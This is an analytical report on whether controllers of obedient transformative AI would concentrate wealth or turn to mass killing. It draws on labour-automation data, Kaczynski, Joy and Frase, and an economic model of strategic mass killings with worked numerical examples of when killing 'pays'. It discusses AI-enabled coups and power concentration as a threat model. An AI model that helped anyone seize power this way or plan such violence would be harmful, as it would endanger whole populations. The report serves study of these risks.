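# Would those who control transformative AI use it to concentrate wealth or for mass violence?

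## The question, the actors and the possible outcomes

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The systems considered here would do so by replacing most human labour, including that of programmers, clerks, police officers and soldiers. Whoever controls them could act without the large numbers of people that every earlier ruler and magnate needed. On one view, those in control would become enormously rich, buy most of what is worth owning and have no reason to hurt anyone on a large scale. On another view, the people they no longer need would be in mortal danger.

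In this report, a *controller* is a person or small group whose instructions the most capable AI systems follow, such as the head of an AI company, a head of state, or a military or civil official. The question assumes that the systems do follow those instructions. Much writing on AI risk concerns the opposite case, in which a system pursues goals that nobody gave it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe, distinguishes the two cases. In what it calls misuse, the human supplies the harmful objective and the AI changes what that human can accomplish, so even a perfectly obedient AI offers no protection.

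Assuming that the AI will obey biases the question slightly towards danger, because it removes a deterrent. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that people who doubt an AI's loyalty may hesitate to seize power with it, since it might turn on them.

In autumn 2026 AI is still far from replacing most labour, though on some measures the gap is closing quickly. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance commissions, such as 3D models, floor plans, advertisements and data analysis, and human judges compare each AI's work with that of a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from a best score of 2.5% when the index came out less than a year before.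 Newer models do well on parts of office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models the regular tasks of their own research institute, Epoch AI, and the two best models scored 65% on average. But none of the six models that Hong (2026) reported on in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* met the standard that the institute expects of an employee. Even high scores on such tests would not mean that AI had automated whole professions, as Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, because the test tasks are more self-contained than a job. Employment figures show a modest effect that falls mostly on beginners. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, in *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), follows twelve US indicators of a shift to an economy in which capital can grow without labour. Seven show no evidence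 of the shift, three show mild evidence and two show strong evidence. In the Lab's payroll sample, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI has shrunk by 3.8% a year since late 2022, while total employment in those occupations has grown by 1.1% a year. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, found that firms more exposed to AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) went on to advertise fewer jobs. One standard deviation more exposure predicted 2.11% lower growth in postings over six months, with no significant effect on senior posts.

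### Who could be a controller

Company heads are closest to the systems. Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic decide, together with their boards and senior staff, how their companies train models, what the models should refuse and who may use them. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already run some models without releasing them to the public, so outsiders may never use the best ones. Altman and Amodei have no army or police force and cannot make law, and they still need their employees. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports, from Anthropic's own figures, that the working hours of the company's AI agents overtook those of its human staff in March 2026, but that the agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

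Heads of state are in roughly the opposite position. The presidents of the United States and China command armed forces, police and intelligence services, and their governments can regulate or requisition a great deal. Neither personally directs the training of a leading AI model, and both rule through ministers, officers and clerks who can delay or refuse orders. They would rely less on such people if militaries automated. 80,000 Hours warns that the makers of a military AI could train it to obey a particular leader or official instead of the law.

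Officials below the top control narrower things, such as export licences, procurement contracts and the rules under which a weapon may fire. An episode from 2026 illustrates their power over AI. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that US export controls interrupted the Remote Labor Index test of Fable 5 when the testers had finished 218 of the test's 240 projects. This is a single press report about a minor disruption, but the officials involved could cut off access to a leading model without having built one themselves.

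Nobody today is a controller in the full sense, because the people who direct the best AI are not the people who direct armed force. The same people could come to direct both by law, by contract or by an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes state power by relying on AI systems instead of human supporters. The result would be power concentration, where a few people make the decisions that matter with no effective check on them. Power is spread much more widely today. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns even 1% of world output.

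### Four outcomes, which can overlap

If power did concentrate to that degree, everyone else could fare in at least four ways.

- *Rule with transfers.* The controllers keep the decisions and pay everyone else an income. The money would come from rents, that is, income from owning something scarce, such as oil, land or AI systems, rather than from working. They might pay out of generosity, or because of a sharing constraint, a rule or pressure that forces rulers to give other groups part of the rents.
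- *Neglect.* The controllers let people lose income, protection or life without setting out to kill them.
- *Subjection.* People stay alive under surveillance and force, and do as the controllers tell them.
- *Mass killing.* The controllers have large numbers of civilians killed on purpose. Researchers draw the numerical line in different places.

Mass killing in this sense falls well short of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a catastrophe could kill billions and still leave survivors, so anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct has to explain why nobody anywhere would survive. They also count it as an existential outcome if humanity remains numerous and prosperous but permanently loses any influence over its own future, which could happen under rule with transfers.

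Concentrating wealth and using mass violence are not mutually exclusive, because wealth is something a controller might want, and violence is mostly a way of getting or keeping what one wants. A controller may use violence to become rich, or become rich first and turn violent later. The same ruler may also treat groups differently, giving citizens a comfortable income and foreigners nothing, while using drones against the opposition. Outcomes can also change over time. Suppose a controller buys up farmland for solar panels and data centres and posts armed robots around it. The people who used to live off that land go hungry, and when they try to take it back, the robots fire. Neglect has then turned into a massacre that nobody planned, even if the controller wanted only electricity.

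Transfers are unreliable for a related reason. If the recipients cannot enforce the payments, the giver can stop them. 80,000 Hours argues that rulers whose position is secure have no incentive to keep serving other people's interests once doing so becomes inconvenient, even if they began with good intentions.

### What a controller might want

The likelihood of each outcome depends on the controller's motive, and "self-interest" is too broad a term to be of much use. A controller who cares about *consumption* wants goods, comfort and perhaps a longer life. Other people matter to this controller chiefly because they use land and energy that could be used for something else, so neglect or displacement is a more natural result than a campaign of killing. The *security of rule* is a more dangerous motive while anyone can still topple the ruler, and less dangerous afterwards. 80,000 Hours observes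 that autocrats repress people partly to protect their power. Leaders certain of ruling forever would have no rational incentive to torture dissidents.

*Dominance over others*, the wish to stand above people and have them know it, requires those people to stay alive, so it points to subjection. The effect of *ideology* is harder to predict because it depends on the belief, which could oblige a ruler to feed the poor or to eliminate some class or people. The Khmer Rouge, whom 80,000 Hours cites as a case of atrocity by a small group with unchecked power, murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. *Cruelty*, harm for its own sake or out of spite, may be rare in the general population, but controllers would not be a random sample of it. 80,000 Hours thinks it quite likely that people willing to seize power have other bad traits as well.

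A controller with total security and unlimited wealth could still kill out of ideology or cruelty, so the argument that they would have "nothing to gain" from killing does not apply to these motives. Actual rulers act from several motives at once, and historians often disagree about which one was decisive.

### What protects ordinary people now

People without office or fortune have two kinds of leverage over those who rule them. The first is that others need their work. Large undertakings depend on persuading, or at least paying, many people, who can strike or quit. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Governments also benefit from keeping citizens healthy and contented, because such citizens produce more and pay more tax. The *intelligence curse* is the argument that AI would end this dependence on people's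 work and give states and firms the incentives of an oil state. It builds on the *resource curse*, the disputed finding that states living on resource rents govern worse and less democratically.

The second kind of leverage is resistance. People can rise up, and soldiers and officials can refuse to suppress them. 80,000 Hours argues that if machines did all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would lose their power, because people would have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to exert.

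Rulers need not stop depending on workers and on human soldiers at the same time. If AI took over most jobs while armies were still human, a strike would achieve little, but a general would still have to worry about the loyalty of the troops. If the army automated first, protesters could no longer hope that soldiers would change sides, but a general strike might still halt the economy. The most worrying combination is probably a population whose work nobody needs but which can still threaten the rulers, because they would lose little by killing it and run some risk by leaving it alone. The reassuring claim about perfectly secure rulers does not apply while this combination lasts, which could be years.

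### The two hypotheses

The *wealth-concentration hypothesis* is the claim that self-interested controllers would use AI to gain economic dominance and would have no reason to kill on a large scale. The best argument for it is that sharing would require only a small fraction of their wealth. If AI multiplied world output by a hundred, the controllers could pay out a sum equal to all of today's world income and give up only 1% of the total. Killing is risky because it gives victims a reason to fight, alarms rival controllers and may split the ruling group, and a very rich person would hardly notice the money it saved. 80,000 Hours adds that material abundance could leave most people better off than the richest are now, and that some of those who end up in power might sincerely want to improve the world, but it does not find such arguments particularly compelling. The argument about wealth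 explains why controllers could afford to share, but doesn't show that they would choose to.

According to the *mass-harm hypothesis*, controllers who no longer need other people would kill them, or let them die, in very large numbers. In its strongest form, the hypothesis applies even to controllers who are not unusually cruel, because it starts from the idea that ordinary people have owed their safety more to their leverage than to the kindness of rulers. Without leverage, they would depend on goodwill, which would have to last through every quarrel, change of mind and succession, since one controller would need to give the order only once. AI could also make a bad regime permanent. 80,000 Hours notes that although human dictators die, a government of AI systems might preserve a dictator's values indefinitely. These considerations show that mass death could happen and that the victims could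 do little about it, but not that a controller would want it or be careless enough to allow it.

The hypotheses conflict only on whether self-interest still gives a controller any reason to keep other people alive, or at least to leave them alone, once those people have lost their leverage. They are not exact opposites. An ideological massacre would not refute the first hypothesis, which covers only self-interested controllers. If a controller motivated only by greed let a billion people starve, that would support the second, even if the controller never wanted anyone dead.

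Sienicki and Sienicki discuss concentrated power as one possible route to catastrophe. Control over AI could give a few organisations disproportionate economic or political authority, they write, but this alone does not establish that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment would follow. Anyone who claims it would must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail, with separate evidence for each step. They do not regard a wide spread of powerful AI as automatically safe either. They do not estimate the probability of extinction, so their argument gives no reason to think this path unlikely. The burden of proof is heavy for those who predict mass violence. A controller would have to command armed systems as well as commercial ones and have some motive to prefer other people's deaths to paying or ignoring them, and rivals, courts and subordinates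 would all have to fail to intervene. Those who expect only a concentration of wealth must also explain why a controller who could easily feed everyone would do so.

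## The prediction that an elite with machines would kill the rest: Kaczynski, Joy and Frase

The mass-harm hypothesis is older than today's AI, and a comparison between workers and horses prepared the way for it. Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, made the comparison several times. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable*, discussed the declining usefulness of horses alongside the spread of tractors. In a 1982 passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he saw reasons to expect that human labour would lose its long-held place as the main factor of production.

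Leontief gave the argument at length in a 1983 chapter for the US National Academy of Engineering, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. The machines of the industrial revolution replaced muscle but needed people to guide them, so employers paid more and more for workers' minds. Computers replace that guidance too. He saw no more reason to assume that a displaced worker would find a job in another industry than that a displaced horse would. Lower wages would only delay the change, as smaller rations of oats could have done for horses, because machines keep improving and workers cannot live on less than a certain amount.

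The number of horses in the United States fell from 21.5 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, according to Green (2018), in *Book Review*. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the analogy, cites figures showing that 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms in 1940, while federally inspected meat plants killed only 19,000, or 6%. The share rose later but never reached half. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, partly because they were fond of them. The population presumably shrank largely because farmers stopped breeding replacements. The horse is therefore a poor precedent for extermination, though a better one for a population that dwindles because nobody has a reason to maintain it.

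Leontief thought the market, left to itself, would deal with workers as it had dealt with horses, but he expected workers to avoid that fate because they can vote. If horses had been able to vote, he wrote, Congress might have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. He expected workers to share out the remaining work through shorter hours and longer holidays, and to supplement their wages with public transfers. In his account, then, the safety of people whom the economy no longer needs depends on their political power, which power concentration would take away.

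### Kaczynski's passage and its readers

Theodore Kaczynski, a former assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley, introduced the idea that an elite might kill workers it no longer needed. *The Unabomber's Ethics* recounts that he killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995. In 1995 he sent a 35,000-word manifesto to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* and threatened to step up the killing if they did not print it. They published it jointly.

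In a few paragraphs near the end, Kaczynski, in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, supposes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people can. Either the machines then make their own decisions or humans keep control of them. If humans keep control, ordinary people may still run their own cars and computers, but a "tiny elite" will run the large systems. Kaczynski thought that elites already did so in his own day, and he expected two things to change. The elite would have better techniques for controlling the masses, and it would no longer need their work, so that they would become "superfluous, a useless burden on the system". What happens next depends, in his account, on the character of the elite:

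- A *ruthless* elite may simply decide to exterminate the mass of humanity.
- A *humane* elite may use propaganda, or psychological or biological techniques, to lower the birth rate until the masses die out and leave the world to the elite.
- An elite of *soft-hearted liberals* may look after everyone. People get food, healthy upbringings and wholesome hobbies, and anyone who is dissatisfied gets "treatment". Kaczynski thought that such people might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals.

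In this version, a benevolent elite rules everyone else, supports them through transfers and keeps them in subjection. The induced decline in births is harder to classify, because nobody has to die early but almost everyone ends up without descendants. Of the possible outcomes, this one most resembles what happened to the horses.

Kaczynski's passage lists possible outcomes, with hardly any argument about which would come about. He gave no reason to think a ruthless elite more likely than a soft-hearted one, and he didn't explain why an elite would bother to kill people whom machines could easily support. He wanted to show that industrial society had no acceptable future and that people ought therefore to destroy it, so he needed every outcome to look bad.

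The passage reached a wide readership through two technologists. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reproduced it in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), where readers learn who wrote it only when they turn the page. Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998, read a preprint of the book, and quoted the whole passage in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured his friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy nevertheless saw some merit in the passage's reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

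He set beside it a prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec that doesn't depend on anyone being ruthless. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving up the prices of these resources until people could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could prevent this for a long while by taxing the robots' output, a remedy similar to Leontief's.

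Joy himself worried most about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, because their products might copy themselves and because individuals or small groups could use them without large facilities or rare materials. He feared that too many people would have the power to destroy. He concluded that the only realistic course was "relinquishment", meaning limits on developing the most dangerous technologies and on pursuing some kinds of knowledge. His model was the unilateral American renunciation of biological weapons and the treaties on biological and chemical weapons that followed. Joy's essay made Kaczynski's argument about an elite famous but did little to develop it. Relinquishment would make such an elite more likely if it bound the public but exempted a few governments or companies.

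### Frase's four futures

Peter Frase, an editor at the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, supplied much of the missing argument. He published *Four Futures* there as an essay in 2011 and expanded it into a book in 2016. He assumes that the economy no longer requires human labour, then asks whether energy and raw materials are plentiful enough to give everybody a high standard of living, and whether people share wealth as equals or an elite controls it. Combining the answers gives four societies.

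| | Resources are abundant | Resources are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| **Equality** | *Communism*: people take what they need and work only at what they enjoy | *Socialism*: a democratic plan rations what each person may consume |
| **Hierarchy** | *Rentism*: owners charge everyone else for access to things that cost almost nothing to make | *Exterminism*: the rich keep what there is, and hide from the poor or kill them |

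Frase illustrates rentism with the replicator from *Star Trek*, a machine that makes any object on demand. In a rentist society, the owners of patents and copyrights would charge a licence fee for the machine and another for each thing it made. But people without jobs could not pay these fees. The owners as a group would therefore gain from taxing themselves to give everyone an income, but each would prefer that only the others paid the tax.

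The word "exterminism" comes from the historian E. P. Thompson, who used it for a different dystopia during the Cold War. Frase arrives at his version by elimination. Capitalists and workers have always been in conflict but also needed each other, and automation ends the capitalists' need for workers. The rich are then left with a large, poor population that might expropriate them. They can buy it off, but this uses up scarce resources and, Frase thinks, encourages further demands. They can also withdraw to gated communities and private islands protected by drones and hired guards, but the guards may one day fail. The remaining possibility, in his words, is "the genocidal war of the rich against the poor".

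Rentism and exterminism have the same machines and the same kind of ruling class, and differ only in how much the rich must give up to keep everyone else alive. If feeding everyone else takes nothing from the rich, they can do it and enjoy being in charge. If energy and land are short, each additional person uses something the rich want for themselves. In *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, Frase told his interviewer, Karlin, that the trouble starts when a decent life for the masses would mean a lower standard of living for the elite.

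This boundary is less firm than the table makes it look. Frase concedes that both of his oppositions are scales with many points in between. Frank Pasquale, a law professor who reviewed the book for Commonweal, objects that some goods, such as the best places to live in a city, stay scarce however many houses a machine can print. Scarcity also depends on how much the controllers want. If they took up a new ambition that needed enough land, they could turn a rentist society into an exterminist one without any environmental disaster.

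Frase does not try to show that any one of the four societies is likely, and he expects a mixture of all four, as Szetela (2020) notes in *Book Review*. Szetela complains that the book spends little time on the political struggles that might bring about communism or socialism. PopMatters' review, *Four Futures*, calls the book a meandering collection of thoughts without a particular line of argument. Frase calls it "social science fiction", and his stated purpose, which the New Statesman quotes, is to "explore the space of possibilities in which our future political conflicts will play out". He told Karlin that none of the futures is our destiny, although many readers find exterminism the most plausible. It would therefore be wrong to cite him as having forecast a massacre, but the essay does claim that if society stays polarised and resources stay scarce, the most plausible path leads to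 exterminism.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, Kaczynski's passage and Frase's reasoning give roughly this argument:

1. Machines can do all the work, including that of soldiers and police, and they obey a small group.
2. The group therefore does not need anyone else's labour.
3. People whose labour the group does not need have no other value to it, and they cost it resources or threaten its position.
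4. Killing them would leave the group better off than paying them or shutting them out.
5. The group is willing to kill them and has the means to do so.
6. Therefore the group kills them.

The question of what controllers would do assumes the first premise, full automation under a controller. Some economists would dispute the second premise even then. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that output is highest when each worker does the task at which he or she is least inferior, so that even people who are worse than machines at everything still have useful work. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains why this did not keep horses in work. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse is useful because letting it plough an acre frees the tractor to haul 10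 more ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse's daily keep, the farmer does better without it. Similarly, people might still have useful work, but the pay may not cover food and rent. Leontief's forecast has not come true so far, however. The same essay notes that US unemployment has mostly stayed well below its 1982 level and that median real wages have not fallen.

Controllers may want to keep people they don't need. Farmers kept horses that were of no use to them, and horses are still used for racing and pony rides because nothing can replace them there. Frase suggests that the rich of a rentist society might employ huge numbers of servants as a mark of status, even though machines could do the work. In the book, the New Statesman reports, he also observes that many powerful people enjoy power over others for its own sake. But power over a few million people would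 satisfy almost anyone's wish for dominance, leaving billions whom the controller neither needs nor wants. Affection would likewise protect controllers' relatives and friends but not most of humanity, whom they would never meet.

Being needed has not reliably protected people either. The Khmer Rouge depended on the rice that Cambodians grew, yet killed many of them. If rulers sometimes kill the workers they depend on, then ending that dependence removes one restraint among several and might matter less than Frase and Kaczynski suppose.

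Killing could benefit the elite by saving resources and by removing a threat. The savings would be trivial in a very rich economy and could matter only under severe scarcity, which is why Frase's scenario requires it. Security is the stronger motive in his account. According to Szetela, Frase argues that killing the poor is easier than repressing them forever. Green quotes him imagining that, with the "excess" people gone, the survivors could scrap their combat drones and live as equals. Frase adds that, as a descendant of Europeans in the United States, he is "the beneficiary of a genocide".

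An army of machines able to kill billions of people could in most circumstances also keep them out of a walled city, which weakens the security motive for killing them. A group strong enough to kill safely has little to fear, and a weaker one would take a great risk by starting a war. The motive makes most sense for a controller who is ahead now but expects to lose the lead, perhaps because the technology is spreading, and so prefers to strike early. Economists have formally modelled when a ruler gains from killing. Even a frightened controller could instead disarm people, watch them, or follow Kaczynski's second branch and wait for their numbers to fall. Frase rejects paying people because it leads to rising demands. His example is the welfare state, under which employers came to fear for their profits and their control of the workplace, but he does not show that this fear ever brought them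 close to mass murder.

Neither writer says much about who would be willing to give the order to kill. As evidence that people would, Frase cites the holocausts of the twentieth century, an American presidential candidate who took pride in executions and a president who had citizens assassinated without trial. These examples show that officials will order deaths and that voters will tolerate it, but killing most of the population is a far bigger step than killing selected individuals. Frase also treats the ruling class as if it were one person, yet in his account of rentism the rich cannot agree on a tax that would benefit all of them. There is no obvious reason why they would agree more easily on genocide. Agreement matters less if one controller could act alone, although the others would then have reason to fear being killed too.

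Frase's account of who would carry out the order begins with human guards, "a lucky few" whom the rich employ to protect them, and he notes that surveillance drones could replace these guards. Obedient AI probably strengthens this part of his argument most, because machines that follow every instruction would not refuse, desert or talk, as human killers can. The New Statesman adds that drones and robots let the people responsible keep their distance from the killing.

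The argument is considerably stronger if it concludes only that the group lets people die. It then doesn't have to assume that killing benefits the group or that a controller would order it. It only has to assume that the people who are no longer needed own nothing, cannot vote the controllers out, and occupy or consume things that someone richer will pay for. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) raises this possibility when it asks what would happen to people without property if, like horses after the 1910s, they were no longer worth their keep. Frase told Karlin that the superfluous might die in an open campaign of genocide or through mere "malign neglect", as resource wars, climate disasters and untreated epidemics killed them. Pasquale, summarising Frase's book in Commonweal, writes that systematic killing of the poor could follow in a very unequal society that runs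 short of food and water, while neglect is "virtually guaranteed".

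## A model of when rulers choose mass killing, and its data

Kaczynski and Frase barely defend the premise that an elite would gain more from killing people than from paying them or shutting them out. In *Strategic Mass Killings* (2015), the economists Esteban, Morelli and Rohner model when this is true of a government. They assume rulers who feel no hatred and want only income, the kind of ruler who should be harmless under the wealth-concentration hypothesis. They predict that mass killing is most likely where natural resource rents are large, labour is unproductive, the population is polarised and institutions constrain how rulers may divide the rents.

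### Players, moves and payoffs

The country in the model has two groups, divided by ethnicity, religion, race or class, and one of them holds the government. Everyone produces the same amount and pays part of it in tax. The government also has an income from natural resources. In the working-paper version of the article, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) interpret this income broadly, as all public revenue that doesn't require much labour. The government pays out everything it takes in, so the groups compete over how to divide it. They move in three stages:

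1. The group out of power decides whether to rebel. A rebellion has a fixed cost, because the police can easily break up a movement that is too small.
2. If there is a rebellion, both groups choose how much to spend on fighting. Each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending.
3. The winner, or the incumbent if nobody rebelled, divides all future revenue and decides how many members of the other group to kill.

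In the model, each group acts as a unit and maximises its own income minus what it spends on fighting. The model leaves out scruples, revenge and ideology. "Killing" also covers driving people out, since both make the other group smaller.

The winner faces two limits. The first is the sharing constraint, which requires that the losers receive at least a fraction *s* of their proportional share of government revenue. If the losers are 40% of the population, their minimum is 40% of the revenue when *s* is 1, 20% when *s* is 0.5, and nothing when *s* is 0. The constraint comes from the losers' ability to rebel again, any commitment to democracy, and foreign governments and lenders who make aid or trade conditional on fair treatment. The second limit is a cap on killing, set at the number of deaths that would lead foreign powers to intervene with force. Esteban and colleagues treat the two limits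 as independent. International lenders can press for fair treatment for years after a war, whereas stopping a massacre requires soldiers and usually a decision by the UN Security Council.

### When killing pays

Let *R* be the government's annual rents, *N* the population and *t* the tax that each person yields in a year. Each member of the losing group receives *s* × *R*/*N* from the rents. Each also pays *t* in tax and gets *s* × *t* of it back, because the sharing constraint applies to all government revenue, so the winners keep (1 − *s*) × *t*. Wiping out the whole losing group therefore raises the winners' income if

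*s* × *R*/*N* > (1 − *s*) × *t*.

Equivalently, *s* must be larger than the share of taxes in government revenue. If the country has no rents, or the winners don't have to share, the left side is zero and killing can only lose money. Higher rents make killing more attractive. So do low productivity and a weak tax administration, because both reduce *t*.

Killing only some of the losers may not pay even when killing all of them would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 6 million winners and 4 million losers, rents are $100 billion, each person yields $8,000 in tax, and *s* is 0.5. If the winners kill nobody, they receive $144 billion of the government's revenue. If they kill a million people, they receive $143.3 billion, because the surviving losers' share of the population falls too little to make up for the lost taxes. They break even at 2.5 million deaths and receive $148 billion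 if they kill all 4 million. A winner who cares only about income will therefore kill either nobody or as many as possible. Killing would not pay if foreign powers would intervene at a million deaths, but it would if they would wait until 3 million.

Group size matters for a similar reason. With the same rents and taxes, a ruling group of 6 million has to kill 2.5 million people to break even, while a ruling group of 4 million has to kill 5 million. If each group had 5 million members, either would break even at 3.75 million. Suppose the cap is 4 million. In the country split 60 to 40, only the larger group would carry out a massacre after winning, so the smaller group has more to lose and fights harder. In the evenly split country, both groups know that whichever wins would carry out a massacre, so both fight harder than they would if defeat meant only a smaller income.

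The most surprising prediction is that a stricter sharing constraint can encourage mass killing. Fairer sharing makes civil war less intense, because there is less to gain from winning. But it also ties the losers' income more closely to their numbers, so killing some of them becomes more profitable. According to Esteban and colleagues, a government forced to treat a minority better might therefore kill part of it first, even if nobody had rebelled. They conclude that if outside powers must choose, they should lower the number of deaths at which they would intervene rather than press for fairer shares. In a later chapter, *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings* (2016), they are more cautious and warn against judging either policy without considering a country's economy and social divisions.

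Their main illustration is Darfur, in western Sudan, where mass killing began in 2003. Estimates of the dead range from 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million of the region's 6.5 million people had to leave their homes. Sudan was becoming an important oil producer, its productivity was low, and peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised expectations of elections. It was also becoming clear that foreign powers would hesitate to intervene. The economists chose Darfur because these conditions fit their model, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it.

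### The data

Esteban and colleagues define mass killing as the killing of substantial numbers of defenceless people outside military action against an enemy's forces. They give 50,000 deaths as the most widely accepted threshold. Their data come from the Political Instability Task Force, for which the political scientist Barbara Harff directed the collection of cases. The dataset contains about 50 episodes since the Second World War, in which between 12 and 25 million civilians died, an average of roughly 240,000 to 500,000 per episode.

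The model predicts that mass killing is less likely in wars between countries than in civil wars, because two countries have no common budget and neither gains a larger share by reducing the other's population. Wars between 1960 and 2000 support this prediction, since 50 of 152 civil wars involved mass killing and none of 23 interstate wars did. If interstate wars involved mass killing at the same rate as civil wars, the chance of finding no case among 23 would be about 1 in 10,000. The Korean War, just before this period, did involve mass killing, but it had many features of a civil war. The comparison shows that something about civil wars makes them far more dangerous to civilians, but a shared budget is only one difference. In a civil war, the enemy's supporters also live among the population, and the winner has to go on living with the loser.

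Esteban and colleagues test the role of rents more directly with data on countries and on ethnic groups. They report that both datasets confirm the importance of oil, gas and diamonds, along with the model's other main factors. The ethnic-group data follow individual groups over time, and in the working paper they describe their statistical analysis of massacres and expulsions as the first to use such data. National data show only that a country with oil had a massacre somewhere, while group data can help show which groups become victims.

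Earlier studies that Esteban and colleagues review mostly fit the model. Mass killing is more common in countries with a few large ethnic groups than in countries with many small ones, and governments, not rebels, carry out nearly all of it. Natural resources appear to raise the risk in Africa. The findings on income fit less well. Some researchers found fewer mass killings in richer countries, as the model predicts, but others found the highest risk at intermediate incomes. If unproductive labour were the main danger, the risk should be highest in the poorest countries.

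These results are too weak to rely on heavily. Esteban and colleagues say that the known facts about mass killing heavily inspired their model, so its agreement with those facts is weak evidence for it. Fifty episodes is a small sample, and an episode that lasts for years appears in the annual data once for each year. Oil's effect could also have other explanations. Oil gives rebels something to fight for and governments money for weapons, and it makes foreign customers reluctant to complain. Even in the model, higher rents intensify the fighting as well as encouraging massacres. We would therefore expect oil and mass killing to be correlated even if no ruler ever calculated how much a smaller population would save.

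The sharing constraint is even harder to test, because it describes how much rulers would be forced to pay if they tried to pay less. Esteban and colleagues note that quantitative research had looked almost entirely at countries' level of democracy and hardly at the process of democratising, which is when their model predicts danger. They rely on historical work by the sociologist Michael Mann, who concluded that newly democratising regimes were more likely to commit murderous ethnic cleansing than stable authoritarian ones. Mann's finding is consistent with the model, but it may have another explanation, which is that regimes facing their first real election are afraid of losing power.

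These data also leave out neglect, so the tests bear only on the half of the mass-harm hypothesis that concerns deliberate killing.

### A simplified example

The condition is easier to apply in a simplified form, which is not the economists' own formula. Assume that the other people have a claim on the rents only, that the rulers keep all the taxes, and that killing costs *c* per person, including weapons, lost trade and foreign sanctions. Removing the others then pays only if

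*s* × *R*/*N* > *t* + *c*.

With rents of $100 billion, a population of 10 million and *s* = 0.5, the left side is $5,000 per person. Let killing cost $1,000 per person throughout.

| Case | Claim on the rents, per person | Lost tax plus cost of killing, per person | Rulers' gain or loss, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive labour (*t* = $8,000), sharing (*s* = 0.5) | $5,000 | $9,000 | −$4,000 |
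| Worthless labour (*t* = 0), sharing (*s* = 0.5) | $5,000 | $1,000 | +$4,000 |
| Worthless labour (*t* = 0), no sharing (*s* = 0) | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |

The result for productive labour depends on the simplification. In the full model the rulers have to share taxes too, so they lose only $4,000 when a taxpayer dies. If killing cost nothing, they would gain $1,000 per person killed, and each person would have to yield more than $10,000 in tax to be safe. If killing cost $1,000 per person, the rulers would break even. The results for worthless labour are the same in both versions, because there are no taxes to share.

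Worthless labour alone gives rulers no financial motive to kill. They keep the whole $100 billion whether the others live or die, so killing would waste money. If they must also share the rents, they can have a motive, because each person is then owed a share and contributes nothing to offset it. The example covers only one year. If the shares are owed every year and the rulers pay for the killing only once, the savings might eventually exceed even a very high cost of killing.

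In the case without sharing, people's work is worth nothing and they receive nothing, so they have no income unless they have land or savings. In the model they survive because nobody kills them, but in reality many would starve, so removing the sharing constraint would replace a possible massacre with deadly neglect.

The condition compares removing everyone with removing no one, which matters a great deal when the ruling group is small. Suppose there are 1,000 rulers in the same country of 10 million, with worthless labour and *s* = 0.5. The others make up 99.99% of the population and can claim almost exactly half of the rents. If the rulers killed half of them, the survivors would still make up 99.98% and could claim nearly the same amount. The rulers would gain about a dollar for each person they killed, at a cost of $1,000 each. They would profit only if fewer than 4,000 of the others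 survived. A proportional claim therefore gives a tiny elite no financial reason for any massacre short of near-total extermination, which would be much harder and riskier.

This changes if each person can claim a fixed sum. If rulers must pay everyone $5,000 a year, each death saves them $5,000 a year, and they could profit from killing any number of people. The danger therefore depends partly on how the payment rule is written. A guaranteed income per person ties what rulers pay to the number of survivors more closely than a guaranteed share for the whole population does.

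### From resource rents to AI profits

Esteban and colleagues wrote about governments and ethnic groups, and every step from their model to controllers of transformative AI is an inference.

Treating AI profits like oil revenue is an inference, but the paper's broad definition of rents supports it, since AI profits would be income that requires little labour. AI could produce far more of this income than any oilfield, however, and the effect of greater wealth depends on how much of it people can claim. Suppose rents in the example rose from $100 billion to $10 trillion. If each person could claim half of an equal share, the claim would rise from $5,000 to $500,000, and the controllers' gain from removing everyone would rise with it. If each person could claim only a fixed $5,000, total claims would fall from 50% to 0.5% of rents. The argument that controllers could easily afford to share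 assumes a fixed sum, as does Frase when he treats abundance as a source of safety. The model implies that a population that successfully demanded a constant proportion of growing profits would be in more danger as it grew richer.

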